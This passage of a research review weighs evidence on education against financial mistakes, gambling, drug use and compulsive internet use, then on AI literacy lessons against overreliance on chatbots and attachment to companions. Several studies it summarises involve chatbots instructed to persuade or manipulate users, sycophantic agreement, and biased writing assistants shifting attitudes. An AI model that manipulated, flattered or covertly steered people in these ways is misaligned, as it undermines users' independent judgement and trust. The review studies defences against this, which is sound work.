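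The setting also left unusual room for improvement. In the comparison group, 55% of pupils believed that exorcism could cure snake bites. Only 11.5% of pupils owned a mobile phone, and well-taught courses were rare, so this course may have stood out. Amar and colleagues warn against assuming that the course would work as well in other poor regions without the same support. A teenager with a companion app faces a different problem, because the app, unlike the lesson, is available every night.

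The course combined many elements, so the trial can't show which of them mattered. Badrinathan told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the next step is a study comparing two ways of teaching media literacy in Brazilian public schools.

### The dispute over financial education

There is more long-term evidence on behaviour from courses on saving, borrowing and budgeting than from courses on misinformation. *Financial Literacy, Financial Education, and Downstream Financial Behaviors* (Fernandes, Lynch and Netemeyer, 2014) reviewed 201 studies and concluded that financial literacy programmes explained only 0.1% of the variance in financial behaviour. Even courses with many hours of teaching had negligible effects 20 months or more later.

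Kaiser, Lusardi and colleagues (2022), in *Financial education affects financial knowledge and downstream behaviors*, reached a more favourable conclusion from 76 randomised trials with more than 160,000 participants. Their 2020 working paper, which gives the detailed figures, reports average effects of 0.20 on knowledge and 0.10 on behaviour.

The disagreement is partly about how to describe the same number. "Variance explained" is the square of a correlation, which makes small effects look even smaller. If a programme explains 0.1% of the variance, the correlation is about 0.032, which converts to an effect size of about 0.06. Kaiser and colleagues note that the median education programme in developing countries has an effect of about 0.13 on learning. That explains less than 0.5% of the variance, but by one estimate it equals more than half a year of ordinary schooling.

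The reviewers also had different evidence. Only 13 of the trials available to Fernandes and colleagues were randomised, and the average effect on behaviour in those trials was 0.018. When Kaiser and colleagues applied a similar method to the larger set of trials, the average rose to 0.065. They also report that the earlier review made four errors in recording data from randomised trials.

The remaining difference comes from how the reviewers averaged the results. The 2014 reviewers assumed that every programme has the same true effect, so very large trials dominate their average. Kaiser and colleagues assumed that true effects vary, which gives smaller trials more weight and raises the average from 0.065 to 0.10. Their assumption is more sensible here, since the programmes ranged from a brochure to intensive classroom teaching. But 0.10 is an average across those programmes, so a government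 that chose a brochure should not expect an effect that large.

On whether the effects last, the two reviews are closer than their conclusions suggest. Kaiser and colleagues grouped the behavioural results by how long after the programme researchers had measured them:

| Time since the programme | Trials | Average effect on behaviour (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 34 | 0.099 |
| 6 months or more | 28 | 0.071 |
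| 1 year or more | 18 | 0.088 |
| 18 months or more | 10 | 0.065 |
| 2 years or more | 7 | 0.057 |

The average effect is lower after six months, but there is no further statistically significant decline. However, the groups overlap, and the table mostly compares different programmes rather than the same people over time. A trial that lasts two years may also have tested an unusually good course. Fernandes and colleagues based their estimate of decay on only 29 observations. Kaiser and colleagues repeated the analysis with 419 observations, but the result was too uncertain to show a pattern, and they concluded that the evidence neither supports nor refutes decay beyond six months.

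Some longer-term evidence comes from American states that began requiring personal finance for high school graduation. Researchers compared pupils who graduated just before and just after the rule changed, and states with and without the rule. Kaiser and colleagues cite several such studies in which the requirement raised young adults' credit scores and reduced their debt defaults. In one study they cite, older state rules, which often meant a single talk by someone from a bank, had no effect on investment or credit management. These comparisons are weaker evidence than randomised trials because states may have changed other policies at the same time, but many use financial outcomes instead of survey answers.

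Fernandes and colleagues recommend "just-in-time" teaching, given shortly before a particular decision. A person who opens a savings account the week after a class may keep saving long after forgetting the lesson. Deleting a companion app might have a similarly lasting effect, if the person doesn't reinstall it. But someone who keeps the app and resolves not to open it after midnight has to make that choice again every night, and will need to remember why.

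## Does education work against gambling, drug use and compulsive internet use?

School lessons on gambling reliably improve pupils' knowledge, but pupils gambled less after only a few of them, and the best-known drug programme in the United States hardly changed drug use. Studies of programmes against compulsive internet use report much larger benefits, but mostly from small trials in which pupils rated themselves. These programmes all target habits that are hard to stop, so they may be a better guide to emotional overreliance than lessons about false news.

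### How close the comparison is

Someone who believes a false headline may need only a correction. But a gambler or a heavy social media user gets something from the habit, such as excitement or relief from a bad mood, and often already knows it is harmful. In a survey of 1,933 American adults reported in *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), more than half felt they used their smartphones too much, and about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. Overreliance on a chatbot can look similar. The companion user who told her chatbot that she felt sad to be venting to an AI had already noticed the problem.

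The comparison is weaker on what people would lose by stopping. A drug course can aim for no use, and a gambling course can show that players lose money on average. A course on AI companions has no equivalent fact to teach, and a companion may give a lonely person real support. Teachers also have no agreed safe level of use to recommend.

Social media is a closer match in this respect. Allcott and colleagues estimate that excessive use costs Americans well-being worth about $20.3 billion a year. But they also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. People can use a product more than they would like and still be better off with it, so the aim is to reduce excessive use without losing the benefits.

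### Gambling lessons

*Systematic Review of Empirically Evaluated School-Based Gambling Education Programs* (Keen, Blaszczynski and Anjoul, 2016) covered 19 studies of pupils aged 10 to 18. All 19 found gains in knowledge or beliefs, such as a better grasp of odds and chance. Only nine measured gambling behaviour, and five of those found a significant change. Four studies followed pupils for six months or more, and the only one that continued for a year didn't measure gambling behaviour. The reviewers rated four studies as strong, six as moderate and nine as weak.

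Even the five positive results are weaker than they first appear. The largest of these trials involved 2,109 pupils and tested a single 90-minute lesson. Oh, Ong and Loo (2017), in *A review of educational-based gambling prevention programs for adolescents*, list its effect sizes as 0.18 on knowledge, 0.15 on attitudes and 0.02 on current gambling. Keen and colleagues found problems with three of the others. One paper's results section reported more gamblers among the taught pupils, but its discussion described a reduction. Another found fewer self-described problem gamblers among taught pupils than in the control group, but no significant change within either group over time. A third reported a fall in gambling but did not compare it statistically with the control group.

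The remaining trial, of an online course for 168 pupils, is more encouraging. The course reduced gambling problems by 0.23 standard deviations after a month, and pupils who gambled often improved more than those who didn't. Perhaps a course can help the minority who have a problem, even if it does little for the rest. But frequent gamblers also had more room to improve, and the result covers only one month.

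A benefit from education is hard to detect because most pupils have little to change, as in the Taiwanese trial on weight-loss products. In one gambling study, the median loss was $10 over three months.

Questionnaires can also make a course look more effective than it was. *Efficacy of the School Gambling Prevention Program "What's at stake?"* (Lloret-Irles and Cabrera-Perona, 2026) tested four 50-minute sessions in a trial with 6,308 Spanish pupils. Among taught pupils who answered questions about gambling problems, the share classed as at-risk or problem gamblers fell from 34.8% before the course to 12.8% a week after it. The questions covered the previous 12 months, so a few weeks of better behaviour could not have produced that fall. The paper attributes it to a change in how pupils saw their own gambling.

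Another, simpler explanation is that the number of taught pupils answering those questions rose from 699 to 1,554. Only pupils who said they had gambled were supposed to answer them. The share of at-risk and problem gamblers among all the taught pupils surveyed barely changed, from 4.8% to 4.6%. The course did slightly reduce pupils' intention to gamble. The researchers had planned a six-month follow-up, but too many pupils dropped out for them to use it.

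Later reviews differ on whether gambling prevention programmes work. Monreal-Bartolomé, Barceló-Soler and colleagues (2023), in *Preventive Gambling Programs for Adolescents and Young Adults*, reviewed 32 studies and found generally good results for the frequency and severity of gambling. Talebi and Bazrafshan (2025), in *Effectiveness of preventive gambling interventions in adolescents*, pooled 15 studies with 4,201 participants and found low-certainty evidence that did not robustly support the programmes. The results may differ partly because the 2023 review also covered university students, whose programmes often selected people who already showed signs of a problem.

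### Seventeen lessons from a police officer

Drug Abuse Resistance Education, known as D.A.R.E., began in Los Angeles in 1983. Police officers normally taught its 17 weekly lessons, and by 2007 it had reached 26 million American children. In 1991 the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, commissioned an analysis of the existing studies. The researchers reported in 1993 that the programme had failed to reduce drug use and was less effective than programmes with far less government funding. D.A.R.E. had expected the results to provide "ammunition" against its critics, according to Youth Today's *A DAREing Rescue* (2001).

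Pan and Bai (2009), in *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review of the Effectiveness*, of D.A.R.E., examined 20 studies with control groups. The average effect was 0.05 on drug use, including tobacco and alcohol. It was 0.10 on a broader set of outcomes that included resistance to peer pressure, self-esteem and attitudes towards drugs. Their review has no separate figure for knowledge. The evidence has one great strength, which is that some studies followed pupils for up to ten years. Grouping the individual results by length of follow-up gives these simple averages:

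| Time since the programme | Drug use (d) | Attitudes and social skills (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight afterwards | 0.09 (5 studies) | 0.23 (4 studies) |
| 1 to 2 years | 0.05 (6 studies) | 0.08 (4 studies) |
| 3 to 10 years | 0.02 (7 studies) | 0.01 (5 studies) |

The studies in each row followed different pupils, so the table shows only roughly how the effects faded. The 0.09 average for drug use also depends heavily on one evaluation with 28 pupils in its control group, and without that evaluation the average is 0.03. Still, the table suggests that D.A.R.E. had a small effect on attitudes and social skills that disappeared within a few years, and that it never had much effect on drug use. Pan and Bai also found that effects on attitudes and social skills tended to be smaller in studies with more rigorous statistics.

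D.A.R.E. has since adopted a different curriculum, *keepin' it REAL*, so the old results may no longer apply. For *D.A.R.E./keepin' it REAL elementary curriculum* (2023), Hansen, Beamon and colleagues surveyed 6,122 pupils before they took the new course. The pandemic disrupted the study, and only 24% of those pupils completed a usable survey a year later.

Evidence on vaping education is mixed. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of School-Based Preventive Interventions Targeting E-Cigarette Use* found a benefit straight after the lessons but no significant benefit at the longest follow-up, which ranged from 6 to 36 months. The benefit became significant again when the reviewers left out follow-ups of less than a year, so it didn't clearly fade with time. Lessons reduced vaping in three of the six trials, and one programme increased it. A course on AI companions could also backfire, for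 instance by making them sound more interesting to pupils who had never tried one.

### The large effects reported for internet addiction

Programmes against compulsive internet use seem to work far better than those against gambling or drugs. *Impact of health education on internet addiction, internet use time, and social media addiction* (Arana-Rodríguez, Garrido-Fernández and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 studies of adolescents. It pooled six of them and found that health education reduced internet addiction scores by 1.88 standard deviations. The average taught pupil would then score lower than about 97% of untaught pupils, which is hard to believe for a school course.

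The six pooled studies had only 859 of the review's 13,562 participants. The average excludes the two largest trials, with 5,101 and 3,328 pupils, because the reviewers could pool only studies that reported the necessary figures. Those two trials had about 62% of the review's participants and found no significant benefit, so the average leaves out the most important evidence against a benefit.

The pooled result also comes from the first measurement after each course, when pupils are most likely to remember which answers their teachers want. Researchers who followed pupils for longer did so for between one month and a year. Arana-Rodríguez and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

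*The effectiveness of school-based interventions to reduce problematic digital technology use* (Žmavc, Horvat and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies of school programmes, including some on smartphones and gaming. Scores for problematic use fell by 1.47 standard deviations after the programmes and were still 1.13 lower at follow-up. Screen time was only 0.15 standard deviations lower at both points. Neither this meta-analysis nor the one by Arana-Rodríguez and colleagues pooled effects on knowledge.

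Some of the gap between 1.47 and 0.15 could be real. A pupil might stop checking her phone in the night and feel much more in control without spending much less time on it overall. The two figures also come mostly from different programmes, since 24 studies measured problematic use and 12 measured screen time. But pupils who fill in a questionnaire on problematic use are judging themselves on things they have just been taught to disapprove of. Measuring screen time depends less on self-judgement, so 0.15 is probably the better guide to what pupils did. Žmavc and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, which may have inflated the averages.

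The newest figures come from *Effectiveness of Interventions for Internet, Smartphone, and Gaming Addictions* (2026), an umbrella review, which combines earlier meta-analyses. It reports an average reduction of 1.44 standard deviations in addiction symptoms, and 0.80 for smartphone addiction. The review covers many kinds of treatment as well as education. Combining meta-analyses can't remove a bias that the original trials share.

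One larger trial did find a lasting benefit. Arana-Rodríguez and colleagues describe a study by Walther and colleagues of 1,843 pupils, some of whom had four 90-minute lessons on internet use, gaming and gambling, with a booklet for their parents. Over the next 12 months, internet addiction scores rose markedly in the comparison group but significantly less among the taught pupils. A course like this may work by preventing a habit from growing, which would not show up in a trial without a long follow-up.

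### Informing pupils or training them

People who gamble to escape a bad mood may need another way to cope with it more than they need to know the odds. *The Efficacy of a Gambling Prevention Program Among High-School Students* distinguishes programmes that only correct beliefs about gambling from those that also teach general skills, such as coping with emotions, solving problems and refusing offers. Programmes limited to beliefs had improved knowledge but had yet to show an effect on gambling itself. Most school courses were closer to the beliefs-only type. Keen and colleagues found that only six of their 19 studies covered coping, problem-solving or decision-making.

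It is less clear whether skills training does better. Lloret-Irles and Cabrera-Perona say Talebi and Bazrafshan's meta-analysis found that social skills programmes reduced gambling more, but the meta-analysis itself found no significant difference between types of programme. Both can be true if skills programmes had a larger average effect but there were too few studies to rule out chance. Longer and more intensive programmes also tended to do worse in the meta-analysis, so adding skills lessons to a course won't necessarily improve it.

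Žmavc and colleagues found larger effects on problematic technology use in programmes that used methods from therapy, involved parents or selected at-risk pupils. These comparisons had limited statistical power and relied on the same self-ratings as the overall average.

Two large programmes that tried to teach skills had disappointing results. D.A.R.E., which was supposed to help children resist peer pressure, may have failed partly because officers lectured about resisting instead of having pupils practise it. Pan and Bai note that later versions gave pupils a more active part. The trial with 3,328 pupils that found no effect on internet addiction had offered 10 to 20 hours on subjects such as resilience, emotional competence and self-determination, which are close to the skills a lonely chatbot user might need. However, the researchers measured the outcome only four months after the start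 of term, which may have been too early.

Training aimed at a specific activity or impulse has had some success. *Therapeutic Interventions Targeted at Problematic Use of Digital Technology* describes a trial by Chung and colleagues that compared two eight-session school courses, one on gaming literacy and the other on coding games. Internet addiction scores fell in both groups, but fell further among the pupils who learned to code. Both courses lasted four weeks, so extra teaching time can't explain the difference. Coding may have given pupils another outlet for their interest in games, whereas the literacy course mainly taught them a new way to think about playing.

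Huth, Brand and Lindenberg (2026), in *Efficacy of a mobile-based approach-avoidance task training (PROTECTapp)*, tried to change impulses directly. In this training, people repeatedly make an avoidance movement in response to pictures of what tempts them. Huth and colleagues tested a three-week version with 92 university students who had high levels of problematic internet use. Those who trained improved more than those on a waiting list. Only the trained group had later follow-ups, so the trial can't show how long the advantage lasted.

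Project Northland, a three-year American programme against teenage drinking, taught pupils and also changed their surroundings by involving their parents and the wider community. *Latest Approaches to Preventing Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* (2000) reports that researchers randomly assigned 20 sites in northern Minnesota to run the programme or carry on as before. By the end, pupils at the programme's sites were less likely than those at the other sites to say they had drunk alcohol in the past week or month. The two groups did not differ significantly in their use of cigarettes or marijuana, which the programme had not targeted. If pupils in the programme had just been giving the answers adults wanted, they would probably have reported less smoking too.

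### People who already want to stop

In 2020, Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment to find out why people who know they overuse social media don't cut down. They use "digital addiction" to mean a combination of habit formation, where use today increases use later, and self-control problems, where people plan to use less but don't follow through. Social media addiction is not a recognised disorder in the main American psychiatric manual.

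About 2,000 adults installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To test for habit formation, the researchers paid some of them $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. If habit played no part, their use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments stopped, but six weeks later it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group.

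To test for self-control problems, the researchers let some participants set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Someone who wants to spend two hours on Instagram has no reason to limit tomorrow's use, yet 89% of those offered the tool used it without being paid to. Their social media use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, with no sign that the effect was fading. On average, participants would have paid $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks.

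These results are hard to explain by a lack of information. Everyone in the experiment had the tracking app, but only some people could use it to hold themselves to a plan. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to the results and estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The time-limit tool therefore removed a little under half of the estimated excess.

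Individuals varied widely around this average. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%. The model's estimate depends on its assumptions about how people make choices. The participants were adults who had answered a Facebook advertisement, and weighting the results to match the national population raised the estimate.

Using less social media had only modest benefits. The payments improved an overall measure of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration. The time limits led to a smaller improvement that could have been due to chance. But both groups reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using their phones longer than intended.

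Education could still help with some of the problems found in the experiment. Participants consistently underestimated how much they would use social media in future. The original paper, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2021), adds that people seem to pay little attention to how use today builds a habit. A lesson could correct both mistakes and teach people to set limits, which most phones and platforms offer but few people use. The 89% take-up came after a survey guided participants through choosing limits that matched their goals, and Allcott and colleagues think that merely offering the tool would have achieved less.

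This kind of help depends on the user wanting to cut down. Allcott and colleagues expect teenagers to have less interest in limits, because they may not yet have settled views on how much social media is good for them. A teenager who is happy with an AI companion may also have less interest in limits, however worried the parents are. And a limit that closes the app after half an hour would end a conversation that is helping someone through a bad night as well as one that has become compulsive.

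## Does teaching people how AI works improve how they use its answers?

Short lessons about AI can make people less easily persuaded by it, but there is weaker evidence that they help people tell its good answers from its bad ones. These lessons deal with chatbots themselves, unlike courses on gambling or false news, so they resemble what a school might teach to prevent emotional overreliance. Most of the trials are small, and none tested people more than two days after the lesson.

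### Reading about ChatGPT's mistakes

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned final-year pupils from Estonian high schools to read either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer version that added an explanation of how ChatGPT generates text, examples of its errors, and advice on using it wisely. Pupils spent about four minutes on the longer text and one minute on the shorter.

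The pupils then worked through eight maths puzzles, each shown with ChatGPT's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Pupils could accept each answer or reject it and try the puzzle themselves.

Pupils accepted wrong answers 52.1% of the time. The rate was 48.7% among those who had read the longer text and 55.9% among the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. But readers of the longer text also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1% in the other group, a statistically significant difference.

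With 36 pupils in the analysis, the trial could reliably detect only very large effects, of nearly one standard deviation. The researchers excluded five pupils who had skimmed the longer text in under 30 seconds, which should, if anything, have made the text look more effective.

Readers of the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not about its limitations, which they may have known already. They also took no longer to make their decisions. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake, so reading can sometimes help. The participants in that experiment were university students, and Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated AI systems used in earlier studies.

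A one-line warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no detectable effect on how often medical students changed their diagnoses. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After students chose one, they read an argument for the other, which the researchers attributed to ChatGPT. Some students, chosen at random, also saw the warning, displayed prominently. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

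These students were already sceptical of the advice, giving it about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier studies, so a warning had little room to reduce its influence. The estimated effect is also imprecise, since the results are compatible with a warning either halving or doubling the odds of changing a diagnosis.

Bad advice can still mislead people after longer training. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. Those randomly assigned flawed ChatGPT suggestions reasoned significantly worse about diagnoses than those given error-free ones. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it couldn't test whether the programme helped.

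### Better judgement or blanket distrust

People who reject more wrong answers may have become better at spotting errors, or they may be rejecting more answers of every kind. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, distinguish the two with a simple ratio:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that people follow bad advice as often as good advice. A higher ratio means better judgement. The same calculation, applied to the Estonian pupils, gives these results:

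| Text | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 1.45 |
| Longer text on errors and use | 63.2% | 48.7% | 1.30 |

If anything, the longer text made pupils' judgement worse. Puppart and Aru doubt that general distrust explains this, because distrust should also have led pupils to accept fewer wrong answers. Pupils did accept wrong answers less often, by seven percentage points, but the trial was too small to show whether that reduction was real.

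Distrust is useful only if the AI is wrong often enough. If it is wrong half the time, as in this experiment, pupils with these acceptance rates make the right choice 62.5% of the time after the short text and 57.2% after the longer one. The longer text would give better results only if ChatGPT were wrong more than about 71% of the time. These figures are rough, but the same reasoning applies to any lesson that makes people doubt everything an AI produces, and such doubt does more harm as AI becomes more accurate.

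Bo and colleagues tested whether a disclaimer could improve judgement in a randomised experiment with 400 American adults. Each person answered two logic questions from a law school admissions test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, first alone and then again after seeing advice from the AI model GPT-4o. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to the problem.

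On the logic questions, the disclaimer reduced both kinds of mistake and significantly improved the ratio. It produced no such improvement on the jars. Two other methods, highlighting uncertain words and giving hints instead of a final answer, made people more willing to reject bad advice on the logic questions but did not significantly improve the ratio. The disclaimer's success is encouraging, but it was one positive result among several comparisons. Bo and colleagues also expect that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears under every answer.

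*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a warning about AI as a source reduced people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific AI-generated misinformation. Information about where a system tends to fail was more useful. In a study by Cabrera and colleagues, which the review also covers, it helped people detect errors and rely on AI appropriately across three kinds of task.

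### Practising with a chatbot

A workshop in a French middle school produced better results than the Estonian text. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom took a two-hour workshop. The workshop taught them how chatbots generate text and why fluent answers can be wrong. In small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt (the request typed into a chatbot) would produce a good answer, tried it, and revised it if necessary.

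Two days later, all the pupils had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three prompts contained the necessary details and three left some out, but the pupils did not know this. The table compares the two groups.

| Measure | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted incomplete prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted complete prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
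| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop pupils seem to have shown judgement more than distrust, since they mainly rejected the prompts that deserved rejection. The difference in how often the groups accepted complete prompts could be due to chance. However, a direct test did not show that the workshop had a larger effect on incomplete prompts than on complete ones.

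The follow-up questions are stronger evidence because a pupil who distrusts a chatbot can stop using it, whereas these pupils kept using it and asked for more. Their higher scores suggest that asking follow-up questions helped, although the gain was modest (d of about 0.30).

The school's timetable, not random assignment, determined which classes took the workshop, and the researchers did not measure pupils' ability in science beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. If they were less able or less motivated than their classmates, their absence would have raised the workshop group's average.

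Better prompting does not always lead to better decisions. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested training against sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users even when the users are wrong. The 60 participants, who had little experience with chatbots, ranked items by usefulness in survival scenarios, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then gave a final answer.

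All participants watched a video on AI literacy that mentioned sycophancy. One randomly chosen group then received general advice on writing prompts, while the other learned to leave their own assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence. After users received this more specific training, the chatbot was less likely to rank a wrong choice in the same position as the user had. But it included users' wrong choices somewhere in its ranking about as often as before, and the final answers of users with the specific training were no more accurate than the other group's.

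Both groups had learned about sycophancy, so the experiment can't show the effect of that lesson alone. It does suggest that a user's skill can help only to a limited extent when the system bases its advice on whatever the user has already typed.

### Learning to resist persuasion

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutorial called LLMimic, in which people play the part of an AI model in training. Over about 15 minutes, they predict the next word in a text, imitate sample answers, and choose between answers to earn a higher reward. Some of the examples show how AI can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to either LLMimic or a video on the history of AI.

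Each participant then talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to charity, hand over money for no particular reason, or choose a particular hotel. People who had used LLMimic had 42% lower odds of being persuaded. If half of the comparison group were persuaded, about 37% of the LLMimic group would be. The effect only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers asked people to act as if real money were at stake, though none was.

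The LLMimic group also rated their own AI literacy higher, averaging 55.2 compared with 51.4 in the video group. But people with higher literacy scores were not measurably harder to persuade, so this gain did not explain the group's resistance. Clerc and colleagues similarly found that pupils' answers to a questionnaire on their views and knowledge of AI did not predict how well they solved the problems. A course on AI companions could therefore change how pupils use them without much effect on their literacy scores.

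The LLMimic tutorial reduced persuasion in all three situations, including the appeal for charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like general resistance, which could also make people less receptive to good advice, such as encouragement to exercise. They also see some signs of judgement. Among those who agreed to pay, LLMimic users offered more to the charity ($72 compared with $63) and less to the chatbot that asked for money without a cause ($43 compared with $61). But the people who agreed to pay were no longer a random sample of each group, so the tutorial may not have caused these differences.

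A much shorter lesson also worked. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Some participants saw a warning that AI models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. Everyone then had a conversation of at least three exchanges with an AI instructed to change their political views. The first experiment concerned housing policy, and the second covered 15 political questions.

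The warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48.1%. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the AI would argue for, but this made no detectable difference. People's general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

The 48.1% is an average of percentage reductions across topics and types of argument. On a 100-point scale, people without a warning moved about 8.4 points towards the AI's position, and warnings reduced this by about 2.1 points on average, which looks closer to a quarter than a half. However, some of the 8.4 points may not have been persuasion. The AI argued against the initial view of everyone who was not near the middle of the scale, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again. The warnings may therefore have prevented more than a quarter of the real persuasion.

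The warning about manipulation may also have made participants reluctant to admit that they had changed their minds. Orchinik and Rand's first experiment included a decision about a $100 donation, so this reluctance is less likely to explain the whole effect, but the other measures were survey answers.

Other warnings about AI influence have failed. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote about social issues with an AI that suggested how to continue their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and people's attitudes moved towards it. Warning people of the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce this shift. The suggestions also influenced people more when they wrote with them than when they read them as ordinary text.

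A forewarned person can recognise an argument in a debate and resist it. But someone who accepts a phrase from a writing assistant makes the argument in their own writing, and most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased. An AI companion may influence users more as the writing assistant did, since it seldom has to argue that they should keep talking to it.

### Why some lessons worked

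The studies differ in their teaching methods, lesson content, and measures of success. The measure of success may matter most. Someone who ignores everything an AI says will score perfectly when the goal is to resist persuasion, but will miss good advice when the AI is sometimes right.

| Study | Format | Main message | Would distrust alone count as success? | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
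| Puppart and Aru | Text | How ChatGPT works and fails | No | No |
| Kıyak and colleagues | One-line warning | ChatGPT can make mistakes | Yes | No |
| Bo and colleagues | One-line disclaimer | Verify and adapt the answer | No | On one task of two |
| Clerc and colleagues | Workshop with practice | Check prompts and answers | No | Yes, modestly |
| Fan and colleagues | Role-play | How training shapes an AI's answers | Yes | Yes |
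| Orchinik and Rand | Short warning | AI may have a motive to persuade | Yes | Yes |

Practice seems to help, since the workshop and the role-play both worked. But it isn't essential, because reading a paragraph was enough for Orchinik and Rand's participants. Differences in trial size may also exaggerate the importance of practice. LLMimic's effect on persuasion converts to a d of about 0.30, while the Estonian text reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 0.25. Only the LLMimic result was significant, largely because that study had 274 people and the Estonian one had 36. The clearer difference is that the Estonian pupils also rejected more right answers.

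Warning people about an AI's motive may be more useful than a general caution that it makes mistakes. A person who knows that ChatGPT can be wrong still has to work out whether a particular answer is wrong, which may require solving the problem themselves. Someone who suspects that an AI is trying to persuade them can discount its arguments without checking each one. Fan and colleagues cite a study by Gallegos and colleagues in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so people may also need to know what the AI is trying to do. But the writing assistant experiments show that knowing about a bias is not always enough.

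Orchinik and Rand also did not compare their warning with one about mistakes, or test it on an AI that was giving accurate and useful advice. They found that general trust in AI held steady, which is reassuring, but a person can trust AI as much as before and still reject a good argument from it.

The time between lesson and test doesn't explain the pattern. The workshop worked when people were tested two days later, while the text and the warning about mistakes failed within minutes. No study in the table tested people a month later, and the effects of lessons on AI could fade as quickly as those of Maertens and colleagues' text about climate misinformation.

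### Accuracy and opinion are not attachment

These studies measured whether people accepted wrong answers, solved problems, changed their opinions or agreed to pay, but not whether they became less attached to a chatbot. Even *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on risk warnings that included emotional companionship among its tasks, asked participants about trust, preferences and confidence in judging when to rely on AI.

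The participants also had no history with the chatbots. In the LLMimic trial, the conversations about money lasted six to ten turns, with a chatbot designed to get something from them. Someone who has confided in a companion chatbot for months may interpret its words differently and give less weight to a warning about its purpose. A user can also reject a companion's bad advice about a friend and still be unable to get through an evening without talking to it.

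*Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) suggests that how people use AI and how much they rely on it may have different causes. In a survey of 382 American undergraduates, AI literacy predicted whether students used AI thoughtfully or let it do their thinking. Their beliefs about the value and difficulty of using AI predicted how heavily they relied on it. The survey was about essay writing and cannot establish cause and effect. But if emotional support follows the same pattern, teaching people how chatbots work might improve how they use the replies without reducing how often they return.

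## Does knowing that a companion is a machine weaken attachment to it?

Knowing that a companion is a machine seems to make people slower to feel close to it, but it doesn't prevent deep attachment. Much user education assumes that people become attached because they forget what they are talking to, or never understood it. If that were right, lessons on how chatbots generate text and the regular reminders that some American states now require should both weaken the attachment.

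The assumption that knowing a companion is a machine weakens attachment to it conflates three states of mind. A user may lose sight of the fact that the chatbot is a machine, or may know that it is a machine but think it has feelings. A user may also make neither mistake and still find its replies comforting, much as people cry at films they know to be fiction. A lesson can correct a lapse of attention or a false belief, but it is less likely to change a response that depends on neither.

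### From ELIZA to Replika

As early as the 1960s, users of ELIZA, a chatbot written by Joseph Weizenbaum, credited it with understanding and empathy because of superficial cues in its language. This tendency, now known as the ELIZA effect, is a form of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to something that isn't human.

In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) compare the impression that a chatbot has a mind to the faces people see in clouds. People who know that a cloud has no face still see one, and the researchers suggest that people who know a chatbot is a program may still respond as if it had a mind. The analogy doesn't test this idea, but heavy users of chatbots describe something similar.

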